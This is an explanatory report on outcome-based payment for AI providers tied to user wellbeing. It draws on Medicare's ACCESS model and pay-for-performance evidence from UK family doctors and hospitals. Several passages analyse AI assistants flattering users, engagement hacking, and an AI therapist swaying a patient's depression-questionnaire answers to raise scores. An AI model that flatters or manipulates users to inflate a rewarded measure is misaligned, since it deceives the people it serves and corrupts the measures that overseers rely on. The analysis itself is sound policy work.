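# Paying AI providers for measured user wellbeing, and what outcome-based contracts in health care and schools show

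## What it would mean to pay an AI company for its users' wellbeing

In an outcome-based contract, some or all of the payment depends on measured results. Some airlines, for instance, pay for engine maintenance by the hour flown, so the maintenance firm loses money when a plane cannot fly. Insurers and governments have made similar agreements with clinics, hospitals and schools for decades, mostly called pay-for-performance. A few researchers now want to extend the idea to companies that run AI assistants. A company would earn more if its users' lives went better by some agreed measure, and less if they did not.

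The provider is the clinic, school or AI company that receives the money. The payer is whoever pays it, which could be a government, an insurer, an employer or a group of users. The rewarded measure is the number that the payment depends on. For an AI assistant, that number would have to represent something very broad, which much of the literature calls "flourishing" rather than "wellbeing". *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes a "Return on Flourishing" as a success criterion for AI and draws on six domains from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning in life, character, relationships, and financial security.

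### How AI companies earn money now

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells subscriptions to consumers, contracts to businesses and metered access to software developers, and it has sold advertising since early 2026. Its revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Businesses bring in more than half of the total, according to remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported by 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*.

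Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, but it is growing fast. In late August OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, the chief financial officer, has since given figures of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. These are all run rates, which project a short period's revenue over twelve months, and holiday shopping probably inflates the latest one. Even at $3 billion, advertising would be only about 6% of revenue.

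A flat subscription rewards an AI company when users decide to renew, a usage fee rewards it for volume, and advertising rewards it for attention that leads to action. Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads mostly appear after its answers, and that advertisers pay for most of them by the click or by the results they get. Consumer AI therefore already has a kind of outcome-based pricing, but the payment depends on the advertiser's outcomes.

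*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that several prominent AI providers promote outcome-based pricing to business customers. It gives the example of a recruiting agent for which the customer pays one fee for each candidate successfully screened and another for each hire. Measuring whether a user has become less lonely is much harder than counting hires. The closest existing arrangement to paying for users' wellbeing is Medicare's ACCESS model, in which the US public insurer ties payment for technology-supported care to patients' health results.

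Critics object to the gap between what earns a company money and what helps its users. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces this gap level by level. A user wants meaningful connection, which the platform counts as daily active users, sells as ad impressions and reports to the markets as quarterly revenue. By then, nothing of the user's original wish is left. People inside the industry share some of the worry. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, lists "engagement hacking" among the existing failures of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and goals.

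*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes how both training and a company's business model can distort what an assistant tells people. Whatever the company's revenue model, human raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, so models learn to flatter. A company that depends on attention and retention has a further reason to tune its assistant towards whatever keeps people coming back. Over long use, this can shift users' own preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

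A new payment scheme acts directly only on the second source. It might also give the company a reason to fix the first, but only if the rewarded measure falls when an assistant flatters its users, and flattered users may well report being happy. The second source may also be weak today, since OpenAI gets 6% of its revenue from advertising and more than half from businesses, and so does not yet seem to depend mainly on its users' attention. But subscriptions depend on retention too, and advertising, the revenue stream with the most worrying incentives, supports the free tier.

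### A go-between that buys outcomes

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* is the most developed plan for changing what AI companies earn money from. The Institute, which researches how to align AI and markets with what people value, treats the problem as one of bad contracts. Ideally a contract would refer to the outcome the customer wants, but outcomes are expensive to specify and check, so sellers charge by the hour or the month. A few large sellers face millions of scattered customers and write the terms themselves. They know more than their customers about what their products do, and they run the dashboards and tune them for growth. An individual contract also leaves out the family and neighbours on whom a person's flourishing depends.

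The remedy is a market intermediary, an AI agent that contracts on behalf of many users at once. For AI assistants it would work roughly like this. The intermediary interviews users about what they hope to get from an assistant, or infers it from past conversations. It groups users with similar aims and, acting as one large customer, agrees on a range of prices with the assistant companies. Later it finds out how the users are doing and pays the company according to the benefit, as the users define it.

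Pooling gives users more bargaining power. The Institute points out that no large company will write a special contract for a customer worth $20. A hundred thousand people who each pay $20 a month are worth $24 million a year, and they can expect the company to meet with them. *Teaming Up with AI* similarly warns that if the AI market settles into an oligopoly, only buyers with enough market power to design their own payment terms will get outcome-based pricing.

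The Institute divides the intermediary's work among five components and explains them using the example of car repair, where the customer rarely knows what the mechanic did.

1. The assessor finds out what customers want (a car that lasts, say, more than one that looks good), records what the shops claim they can deliver, and checks through interviews or performance data whether they delivered it.
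2. The bundler groups customers with similar needs, such as owners of the same model, and looks for shops that suit them.
3. The contract builder sets a floor price and a ceiling price. A confident shop offers a wide spread and a cautious one a narrow band, and the same shop might bid differently for "runs well for six months" and for two years.
4. The central mechanism allocates the bundles to shops, going by their bids, the confidence those bids signal, and past performance.
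5. Working-capital financing lends to the shops or insures them, since otherwise they would have to wait for their money until the results came in.

The third component does most of the economic work, and made-up numbers show how. Suppose an assistant company offers a floor of $12 a month per user and a ceiling of $28. The Institute gives no formula, but the simplest one is a straight line:

payment = floor + s × (ceiling − floor)

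Here s runs from 0, if users got none of the agreed benefit, to 1, if they got all of it. Of the maximum payment of $28, $16 depends on results, so the share at risk is 57%. At s = 0.5 the company earns $20, the same as from an ordinary $20 subscription. A company that expects 0.75 would earn $24 and should prefer this deal, while one that expects 0.25 would earn $16 and should stick with subscriptions. If a company accepts a wide gap between the lowest and highest payments, the intermediary can therefore take this as a sign that it believes in its product, but it is just as consistent with the company believing it can raise the score without improving users' wellbeing.

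Outcome-based contracts are rare because, the Institute argues, they prevail only where three conditions hold. Someone must be able to quantify the benefit, as with an aircraft's serviceable hours. Assessment must be cheap relative to what is at stake, because otherwise providers will go back to focusing on whatever is easy to measure (the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied the theory in 1991). And neither side can know decisively more than the other. The Institute claims that powerful AI changes all three conditions because it can assess qualitative benefits through interviews, do so at much lower cost, and act as a third party that both sides can audit.

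The claim about cost is the easiest to believe, since a language model can hold thousands of interviews for the price of a few human ones. The claim about quantifying is really two claims. The first, that an AI system can produce a number for how someone's life is going, is certainly true. The second, that the number tracks how their life is actually going, has to be tested, and it has to stay true once money depends on it. The claim about information is the weakest of the three. A clinic sees most patients a few times a year, but an AI assistant may talk with its user several times a day, including the day of the interview, and the company keeps a record of what the assistant said. An intermediary that checks in every few weeks has much less information than the company, however good its interviewer.

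A reader who commented on the Institute's essay raised another difficulty, which is that AI companies have limited control over their users' wellbeing. A company can hardly promise wellbeing to a user who loses a job or ignores its assistant's advice, just as a gym can hardly promise health to members who never turn up. The Institute has given more thought to how intermediaries should be overseen. It wants them to be audited nonprofits with transparent assessment methods, and it wants several in each market so that users can leave a bad one.

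The Institute also planned a summer pilot with 200 people, focused on social life rather than AI assistants. The intermediary would ask participants what they found meaningful in their time with others, route payments to the organisers of events and outings, and compare participants' satisfaction with what it would have been without the intermediary. The essay predates the pilot, so it contains no results. Edelman and colleagues later cited market intermediaries as one example of a wider approach, which they called "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing implementations".

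### Who would pay

In the Institute's plan, users pay through their intermediary. *Full-Stack Alignment* keeps that arrangement: thousands of users contract together, and an assistant company earns more when they flourish by their own standards. The paper isn't independent support for the plan, because three of its core contributors, including Joe Edelman, work at the Institute. It does add a theory of what to measure. Love and addiction can't be told apart by clicks and purchases, so Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", structured accounts of what people care about and why. They point to an earlier study in which a language model interviewed a representative sample of Americans about what should guide ChatGPT's answers to hard moral questions, and 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair. That result is encouraging for using interviews to learn what people value,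 but it doesn't show whether an interview can detect that someone's life has improved. *Full-Stack Alignment* leaves open how to assess such benefits without inviting manipulation, and how users and suppliers should divide the risk when outcomes take years.

They also mention that a government could instead tax addictive products and zero-sum financial speculation at a higher rate than activity that serves people. A company that helped its users would then keep more of what it earned, without anyone paying for wellbeing directly.

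Governments already subsidise the AI industry. In *Rethinking EU AI policy*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) at the Oxford Internet Institute propose that policymakers deciding whether to grant or extend a subsidy should require companies to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and then hold them to the prediction. The full paper, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies* (2026), passed peer review at *Royal Society Open Science* in August. It concentrates on three determinants of happiness from psychology: relatedness (lasting bonds with other people and with nature), competence (acting effectively) and autonomy (acting from one's own will). Under this proposal the public pays, through its government, and the benefits are measured for the public as a whole, including people who don't use AI. A family that lives beside a data centre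 and competes with it for water would have a claim even if none of them had ever used a chatbot.

The Oxford version has a timing problem that the intermediary does not, because the support often comes before the happiness. It also uses a broad definition of subsidy. In Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, Sandra Wachter counts tax breaks, public funding, land, water, electricity and the weakening of data-protection and labour law. A government can reclaim a grant from a company that missed its forecast, but it cannot easily reclaim last year's water or restore an old law for that company alone, so most of its leverage would lie in deciding whether to extend support again.

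Laukkonen and colleagues favour AI that supports flourishing, but they see paternalism in any system that treats wellbeing as "a single objective to maximize". Both plans are open to this criticism because a payment formula needs a number. The intermediary would let users define their own outcomes, which weakens the criticism. The Oxford group chooses three determinants in advance, which makes comparison easier but leaves the plan more open to the charge of paternalism.

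### Rival remedies, and what could go wrong

Fiduciary duties, liability for compulsive use and product recall are alternatives to outcome payments. Lange would hold AI developers to the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour owed by a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who exercises judgment over another person's interests. A company that lets engagement metrics shape its assistant would breach loyalty even if no user was harmed. It would have to eliminate the conflict of interest, neutralise it (for example, by separating the engagement team from the people who design the assistant's behaviour) or stop the activity. Liability for compulsive use would let people sue a company whose design caused that use, and product recall would let a regulator pull a harmful model from the market. None of these pays anyone for doing good, but all of them could operate alongside a contract that does.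 Under Lange's proposal, signals that track user benefit create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction scores are only an imperfect proxy for that benefit, and a company that knows its proxy is failing but leaves it unchanged to protect engagement would also breach loyalty.

Providers paid for results may change their behavior to suit the measure. Gaming means raising the rewarded measure without raising the outcome it stands for. The Institute gives the example of a repair shop that bribes customers for good reviews. Cream-skimming means selecting people who will score well and avoiding or losing those who will not. A company paid for the good moods of its companion app's users might advertise to sociable students and make the app tiresome for people with depression. Measurement drift means that the link between the rewarded measure and the outcome weakens over time. For example, after years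 of daily conversation, an assistant's users might pick up its cheerful way of describing a bad week. Their survey scores would rise without anyone cheating, and the same answer would be weaker evidence of wellbeing than before.

Health care and education have faced all of these problems with real money at stake, and researchers have measured what happened. The question is whether paying for a measured result improved the result itself, and by how much. Where it did, we also need to know which contract terms kept gaming, cream-skimming and drift tolerably small.

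## Contracts that already pay software companies for health results

Medicare, which covers people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, already pays technology companies for results through its ACCESS model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched ACCESS on July 5, 2026 as a voluntary ten-year test. It began with four tracks, each covering a group of conditions: early heart, kidney and metabolic problems; more advanced forms of the same problems; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression and anxiety. The depression and anxiety track comes closest to paying for wellbeing, because its results are patients' own reports of how they feel. It is still much narrower than flourishing, since someone can have few symptoms of depression and still be lonely or broke.

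CMS chose to pay software companies for results partly to limit spending. Medicare ordinarily pays for activities, such as a visit or a month of remote monitoring. A clinic can bill for only so many appointments, but an app can contact patients all day at almost no cost. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* warns that adapting activity payments to this kind of care "risks significant cost inflation". Low running costs also make it easier for a company to accept a fee that it may not receive in full. Sutton and Shiff (2025), who work at the CMS Innovation Center, which tests new ways of paying for care, add in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* that paying for results leaves companies free to choose how they treat people, whether in person, by video or through an app.

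An app may treat patients directly under a clinician's supervision. The company must enrol in Medicare as a health-care provider and appoint a physician to oversee care. If its software counts as a medical device, the software normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a pilot called TEMPO, in which the FDA can let companies use certain devices in ACCESS before it authorises them, while the companies collect data on how well the devices work. Patients must give a separate, fuller consent. In principle, an AI therapist could therefore earn outcome payments before the FDA has authorised it.

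### From enrolment to the final score

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with depression finds an ACCESS company in Medicare's public directory. Before the company checks whether she is eligible, it must tell her that a random draw may put her in a comparison group. In the first year, CMS assigns one applicant in ten to that group. People in the group keep all their usual Medicare benefits but cannot enter the track for 12 months. If she gets a place and consents, she must stay with the company for at least 90 days before she can leave or switch to another.

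The track excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts, a psychotic disorder, bipolar I disorder or moderate to severe dementia, among other conditions. This is a sensible precaution with lightly supervised software, but it means the results will not cover the people at greatest risk.

The company must send CMS her scores on two questionnaires within 60 days of enrolment. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression and is scored from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 has seven questions about anxiety and is scored from 0 to 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms. She needs a score of at least 10 on either questionnaire to enter at the first-year rate.

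The request for applications named these questionnaires, and CMS set the numerical targets in a later document, *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies until the end of 2027. A PHQ-9 score that starts at 10 or more must fall by at least 5 points, and a GAD-7 score that starts at 10 or more must fall by at least 4. A score that starts below 10 must end below 10. A patient counts as a success only if she meets both targets. For example, a patient who starts at 16 for depression and 8 for anxiety must finish at 11 or lower for depression and 9 or lower for anxiety.

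Measuring from each person's starting point gives companies less reason to avoid people who are very unwell. But a patient who goes from 22 to 17 on the PHQ-9 meets the target, although clinicians usually call a score of 17 moderately severe depression, while one who goes from 13 to 9 misses it despite no longer scoring high enough to enter the track. CMS describes the required improvement as the smallest change that matters clinically, well short of the goal of treatment.

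The company reports new scores roughly every three months during the year. These scores don't affect whether she meets her targets, but if the company fails to report them on time, it can't count her as a success or continue billing for her. At the end of the year, she also answers one question about how much she has changed since treatment began, on a seven-point scale from "very much improved" to "very much worse". The company must submit her answer, but the answer doesn't affect its payment. CMS plans to use these answers to check whether a 5-point fall on the PHQ-9 corresponds to an improvement that patients notice. The question therefore serves as an audit measure, a separate, unrewarded measure of the same goal that helps check the rewarded one. It is a weak check because the same company collects both measures from the same patient at about the same time.

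The follow-up can be much shorter than the advertised 12 months. In the request for applications, CMS wanted final scores from the end of the year, even for patients who had met their targets earlier, so that it could see whether the improvement lasted. The later rules let a company submit the final depression and anxiety scores up to 180 days early, after about six months, and a success still counts if the patient later gets worse. The company also has some choice over when to measure, since a score may be up to 15 days old and the reporting window stays open until 60 days after the year ends. Depression often comes and goes, so a company that checks on its patients frequently has a fair chance of recording a score during a good fortnight.

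CMS will keep collecting scores after an early success if the company keeps billing, and says it will use them for monitoring and evaluation. The scores should show how many patients relapse, but CMS won't recover the money the company has already earned from those patients.

### Half of Medicare's payment waits for the results

The full fee for depression and anxiety is $180 per patient in the first year and $90 in each follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% and the patient owes the rest, though a company may waive the patient's share if it does so for everyone. Of its $144 for the first year, Medicare pays $12 a month for six months and holds back the other $72 until it knows the results. This is a withhold, unlike a scheme in which the payer pays in full and tries to reclaim some of the money later. The $72 is 50% of the company's possible first-year payment if it waives the patient's $36,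 and 40% if it collects it.

The woman's own recovery doesn't decide the fee for her care. Twice a year, CMS looks at all of the company's patients in the track whose year ended in the previous six months. It calculates the attainment rate, which is the percentage who met every target. A patient who drops out or stops answering counts as a failure, while one who moves out of the company's area or loses eligibility doesn't count at all. The payment then follows a simple rule:

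share of full fee = attainment rate ÷ 50%, but never above 100% or below 50%

Here is what Medicare would pay a company for 100 first-year patients, leaving out anything the patients pay themselves.

| Attainment rate | Share of full fee | Medicare's payment for 100 patients | Extra payment for one more success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 50% | $7,200 | $0 |
| 25% | 50% | $7,200 | $288 |
| 40% | 80% | $11,520 | $288 |
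| 50% | 100% | $14,400 | $0 |
| 80% | 100% | $14,400 | $0 |

An additional success earns the company money only when its success rate is between 25% and 50%. Within that range, each one is worth $288, twice the most Medicare pays for one patient for a whole year. A company at 10% would need 15 more successes before results began to affect its payment, and a company at 50% could help another 30 people recover without earning more under the formula.

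CMS can also expel companies whose results are too poor, which gives those stuck near 10% a reason to improve. It plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, so a company at 80% may attract more patients and referrals than one at 50%. In its request for applications, CMS planned to raise the threshold after a company's first year, but it has set it at 50% for everyone until the end of 2027.

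Medicare will pay for some recoveries that the companies did not cause, because the formula compares patients with their own earlier scores and some people with depression improve without treatment. CMS will use the randomised comparison group to judge ACCESS as a whole, but not to adjust any company's payment.

A second adjustment discourages companies from collecting the fee while another provider treats the patient. CMS counts the patients who did not start a listed substitute service with another Medicare provider. If they make up at least 90% of the company's patients, this adjustment doesn't reduce the fee. At 80%, the company would keep 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, of the full fee. The adjustment can't cut the fee by more than 25%, and CMS applies only the larger of the two reductions.

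For depression and anxiety, the substitutes include a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation and a digital therapy device from another provider. The first version of the list also included starting individual psychotherapy, but CMS has since removed it. The change is good for patients because a company no longer loses money when one of them sees a therapist, though the company still gets the credit if the therapist helps.

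### Who checks the questionnaires

CMS doesn't let companies change the wording, order or layout of the questions, and it asks for screenshots of what patients see. The screen may not preselect an answer or jump ahead to the next question. Companies must keep records of how and when they collected each score. CMS can audit them at random or because a pattern looks suspicious, and it can take back payments for scores that a company can't substantiate.

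These checks work better for blood pressure than for depression. A blood pressure reading must come from a validated cuff that transmits it with a time stamp, and nobody may enter it by hand. For a depression score, CMS relies on the patient's answers, and the company treating her may ask the questions through its own web page. If the treatment is an AI system that talks with her every day, it may have spent the previous week telling her how much she has improved, which could influence her answers. The screenshots would not show this, so an auditor would have to read the conversations to detect it.

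Federal officials are wary of asking companies for too much data. Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* quotes one who said of health-care AI generally that "we don't want to build a whole quality industrial complex around reporting." She wanted only the data needed to show that the technology works, does no harm and improves on what patients get today. Small companies would welcome this, because heavy reporting reduces what they keep of a $180 fee. But if CMS collects less data, it depends more on scores from companies that earn money when the scores improve.

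### What $15 a month buys

The full first-year fee works out at $15 a month, less than an ordinary $20 chatbot subscription. It must cover finding patients, supervising their care, following up on the questionnaires and reporting to CMS. The company also gives up ordinary Medicare billing for the same patients. A family doctor who reviews the company's updates and coordinates care can bill about $30 each time, up to about $100 a year for each patient.

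Many established providers think the fee is too low. Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* takes its title from Anh Kremer, an executive at Sagent Behavioral Health in Minnesota who had welcomed the plan until the rates came out. According to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*, the large digital health companies Omada Health and Hinge Health chose not to apply, and a third, Sword Health, is not taking part either. Omada's president supports paying for outcomes but said the rates would not cover the cost of good care. The strategy firm Capstone warned that participants might lose money.

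Other companies think Medicare set the rates low on purpose. Brandon Ballinger, co-founder of Empirical Health, a start-up built around AI for preventing heart disease, told Fierce Healthcare that Medicare had set them "such that you have to use software, not just headcount". CMS seems to agree. Payerchin (2026), in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*, reports that Abe Sutton, the Innovation Center's director, said the rates require companies to use technology efficiently.

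Even so, CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations by April, most of which had never served Medicare patients, according to PALTmed (2026). By mid-September the number was 160. The AI companies among them include Doctronic, which offers an AI doctor, and Empirical Health. Another participant is Pair Team, whose chief executive thinks the scheme is the right way to give everyone "an AI care manager and AI companion". Other participants include makers of wearable devices, a nutrition therapy service and companies that support groups of doctors. The participants that Fierce Healthcare names are all health companies, and none makes a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT.

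Ashul Govil, medical director of Story Health, told Fierce Healthcare that most of the companies accepted into ACCESS had never really delivered care or shown real outcomes for patients, though he expects Story Health to do well under the program. The price probably explains part of this, because it suits companies that automate most of their work and keeps out some that have a track record but employ more people. If the results are bad, it will be hard to tell whether paying for outcomes failed or whether $15 a month was too little to treat depression.

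### Expansion before the first results

ACCESS has no results yet. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) reports that in late November Medicare was still sending patients letters to explain the scheme. Companies that enrolled people with depression on the first day can submit final scores from early January 2027 until early September. CMS settles payments after the full year ends, so the first figures on how much companies earned are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

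Meanwhile, CMS is expanding the scheme. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that four more tracks will open next spring, for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco. CMS announced them ten weeks after the launch. In February, before ACCESS had treated anyone, private insurers that cover 165 million people also pledged to adopt similar payments. These decisions suggest that payers like the idea, but they don't show whether patients do better.

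The test for making ACCESS permanent is much stricter. The program would have to improve care without raising Medicare's costs, or cut costs without harming care, and CMS's actuaries would have to certify the finding. The random draw should make that judgment far more reliable than comparing people who chose to join with people who did not. But CMS may change or drop the draw in later years, depending on how many people enrol and whether the evaluation can detect an effect.

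In November CMS also published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI. According to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026), it proposes outcome payments for AI used in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. The administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care and to work with states on new forms of payment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It would begin with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates.

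Lifestyle coaching is the item closest to what a general assistant already does for people who ask it about sleep, exercise or stress, but it is also the one where a good outcome is hardest to define. The roadmap judges AI by a "better than today" standard, which weighs AI's risks against the delays and mistakes of existing care. AI could easily meet that standard for someone who would otherwise wait months to see a therapist. CMS told Bettelheim that the roadmap gives a direction for future payment, and officials are still working out how to value some AI services. One difficulty is that many of Medicare's rates reflect how much of a doctor's time a service takes, so Medicare could end up paying for labour that AI has made unnecessary.

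The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which assesses digital health products, takes a similar view. Its *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that current payment models hold back valuable clinical AI and raise costs where doctors and hospitals do adopt it, because most US health care still pays by the visit or procedure. In October, PHTI followed this with a plan that also covers evidence, insurance coverage and delivery of care (Pennic, 2026, *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*). CMS cites the institute's earlier assessments as evidence that digital care can match or improve on ordinary care at lower cost. Those assessments support paying for good digital products, but they don't show whether tying the fee to a PHQ-9 score makes the products better.

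### Prescribed apps and customer-service agents

Germany applies outcome pricing to the app itself. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe approved health apps, including several for depression and anxiety, and the statutory health insurers pay for them. A 2024 law, the Digital-Gesetz, requires at least 20% of an app's negotiated price to depend on its performance from 2026. This puts much less at risk than ACCESS does. The measurements planned alongside this rule cover how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are, and how they rate their own health. Heavy use may mean that an app helps, but paying for it would also reward apps for holding people's attention. It is too early to know whether the rule makes patients healthier.

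CMS mentions AI companies' outcome-based pricing for businesses as part of the background to ACCESS. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, introduced an AI agent called Fin in 2023 and charged businesses 99 cents for each "resolution". It counted a resolution when a customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or when the customer left without asking for more help.

These contracts have produced several years of sales and many resolutions. But because they pay for resolutions, a rising count can't show that customers are getting better help. Some customers who leave quietly have given up rather than solved their problem.

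Under ACCESS, by contrast, a patient who stops answering counts as a failure. This rule is safer for an AI companion, because a lonely user who stops writing to it may have made friends or lost hope, and a company that gets paid either way has little reason to find out which.

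## Deciding whether to pay for outcomes at all: average results in clinics, hospitals and schools

ACCESS won't produce results until 2027, but governments have paid clinics, hospitals and schools for outcomes long enough to show what usually happens. The rewarded measure tends to rise a little, mostly in the first year or two. Evidence that the payments helped people live longer or earn more is much rarer, though some exists.

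### Family doctors in the United Kingdom

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) launched the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), the world's largest pay-for-performance scheme for family doctors, in April 2004. Practices earn points for meeting targets, and each point was worth £130 to the average practice in 2011–12. More than half of the points are for clinical care, mainly of chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Some targets reward a task, such as examining the feet of patients with diabetes. Others reward what researchers call an intermediate outcome, such as bringing a patient's blood pressure under control.

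The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework originally put an unusually large share of a general practice's income at risk. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 20–25%, in a scheme with more than 150 indicators. It has since fallen as low as 8%, according to *General practice characteristics associated with pay-for-performance in the UK* (Srai, Cromwell and colleagues, 2025).

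The targets were easy to meet. *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance* (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013) reports that practices in an early evaluation collected nearly 97% of the available points and that their doctors earned an average of £25,000 more. The new contract for family doctors, which included the QOF, cost £1.76 billion more than the NHS had intended. Some of the increase was deliberate, because the government also wanted to raise doctors' pay and stop them leaving.

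Primary care in England was already improving before its pay-for-performance scheme began. Stephen Campbell and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, reviewed patients' records at 42 practices from 1998 and 2003, before the scheme, and from 2005 and 2007, after it began. At first, care improved faster for asthma and diabetes but not for heart disease. By 2007, improvement had slowed for all three. In surveys, patients also reported seeing the same doctor slightly less consistently.

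Ho and colleagues pooled 11 studies that had enough data to project the old trend forward and compare it with what practices later recorded. The table gives the median difference in percentage points. For example, if the old trend predicted that 70% of patients would get a certain check, a gain of 6 points means 76% got it.

| What the QOF paid for | After one year | After three years |
|---|---:|---:|
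| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| Complex tasks, such as eye screening for diabetes | +24.3 | +10.1 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 |
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 |

The three-year figures may understate the effect of the payments. They are based on the assumption that care would have kept improving at the old rate without the payments, which becomes less plausible as a practice's score approaches 100%. On the other hand, some of the first-year gain probably came from better record-keeping. A practice that had always examined patients' feet but never recorded the exams could raise its score just by recording them.

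Death rates are harder to improve just by keeping better records. Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance*, compared the UK with a weighted mix of other rich countries whose death rates had closely matched its own before 2004. Over the scheme's first seven years, the UK had 3.7 fewer deaths a year from the targeted diseases per 100,000 people under 75 than the mix did, a difference of about 3%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.2 fewer deaths to 0.8 more, so the true effect could be zero. A cruder comparison with all 27 countries gave a statistically significant 12.8 fewer deaths, but it was misleading because the UK's death rate had already been falling faster than theirs.

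The NHS spent about £5.86 billion on QOF payments in those seven years, and nobody knows whether they prevented any deaths. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK* applies the estimated reduction of 3.7 deaths per 100,000 people a year to 59 million people under 75. If that estimate is right, the payments prevented roughly 2,200 deaths a year for about £380,000 each, a price many governments would gladly pay.

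Hospital admissions showed a more encouraging result. One national study that Ho and colleagues reviewed looked at emergency admissions that good primary care can often prevent. By the third year, admissions for conditions covered by the QOF had fallen by about 8% relative to admissions for other conditions. Other health policies changed in the same years, so the QOF may not have caused all of the decline.

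*The role of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Forbes, Marchand and colleagues, 2017) found no evidence that the scheme changed patients' experience of care. *How does the quality of outcomes framework impact on the quality* uses survey answers from almost 3.5 million patients and reports better quality of life at practices that scored higher under the scheme. But all of these practices were in the scheme, and those with healthier patients may find the targets easier to meet.

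The QOF also paid doctors to use a severity questionnaire when they diagnosed depression. Afterwards, doctors prescribed antidepressants for fewer first episodes of depression. They may have spared more people with mild symptoms a drug they didn't need, or they may have left some people without treatment that would have helped.

### Hospitals

Medicare tried bonuses for hospitals in the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration, which ran for six years from 2003. The top tenth of hospitals earned an extra 2% of their Medicare payments and the next tenth an extra 1%. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Ashish Jha and colleagues, 2012) compared 252 participating hospitals with 3,363 that published their results but earned no bonuses. The data covered more than six million patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass surgery.

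According to Irshad and colleagues, about 12% of patients in both groups died within 30 days at the start. The rate then fell by about 0.04 percentage points a quarter in both groups, or roughly one point over six years. The bonuses made no detectable difference, even for heart attacks and bypass surgery, where Medicare explicitly rewarded survival, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *With Pay-for-Performance Expanding Across U.S. Under Affordable Care Act* (2012). The comparison is imperfect because the hospitals in the scheme had volunteered, and 90% of them were private nonprofits, against 61% of the others. But relying on volunteers is more likely to have made the scheme look too good than too bad.

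Congress had already decided to extend the idea to most hospitals through Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, which began in the 2013 fiscal year. Medicare holds back part of each hospital's payments, 1% at first and later 2%, and redistributes the money according to quality scores. Andrew Ryan, who also led the QOF mortality study, and colleagues at the University of Michigan evaluated the first four years by comparing hospitals in the scheme with small, mostly rural hospitals that were exempt.

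Ryan and his colleagues found no significant improvement in clinical care, patients' ratings of their experience, or deaths from heart attacks and heart failure. The estimate for patient experience was −0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely hospitals' scores are spread). Deaths from pneumonia fell significantly, by 0.43 percentage points, which is about one fewer death for every 230 patients.

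An English scheme modelled on Premier had better early results. All NHS hospitals in one region took part, with larger bonuses and more investment in improving care than in the US. *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (2012) reports about 890 fewer deaths in the first 18 months, with a confidence interval from 260 to 1,500. Mortality again fell most for pneumonia, by 1.9 percentage points. *Long-Term Effect of Hospital Pay for Performance on Mortality in England* reports that the region had lost its advantage by 42 months, so the 18-month results alone would have overstated the scheme's lasting effect.

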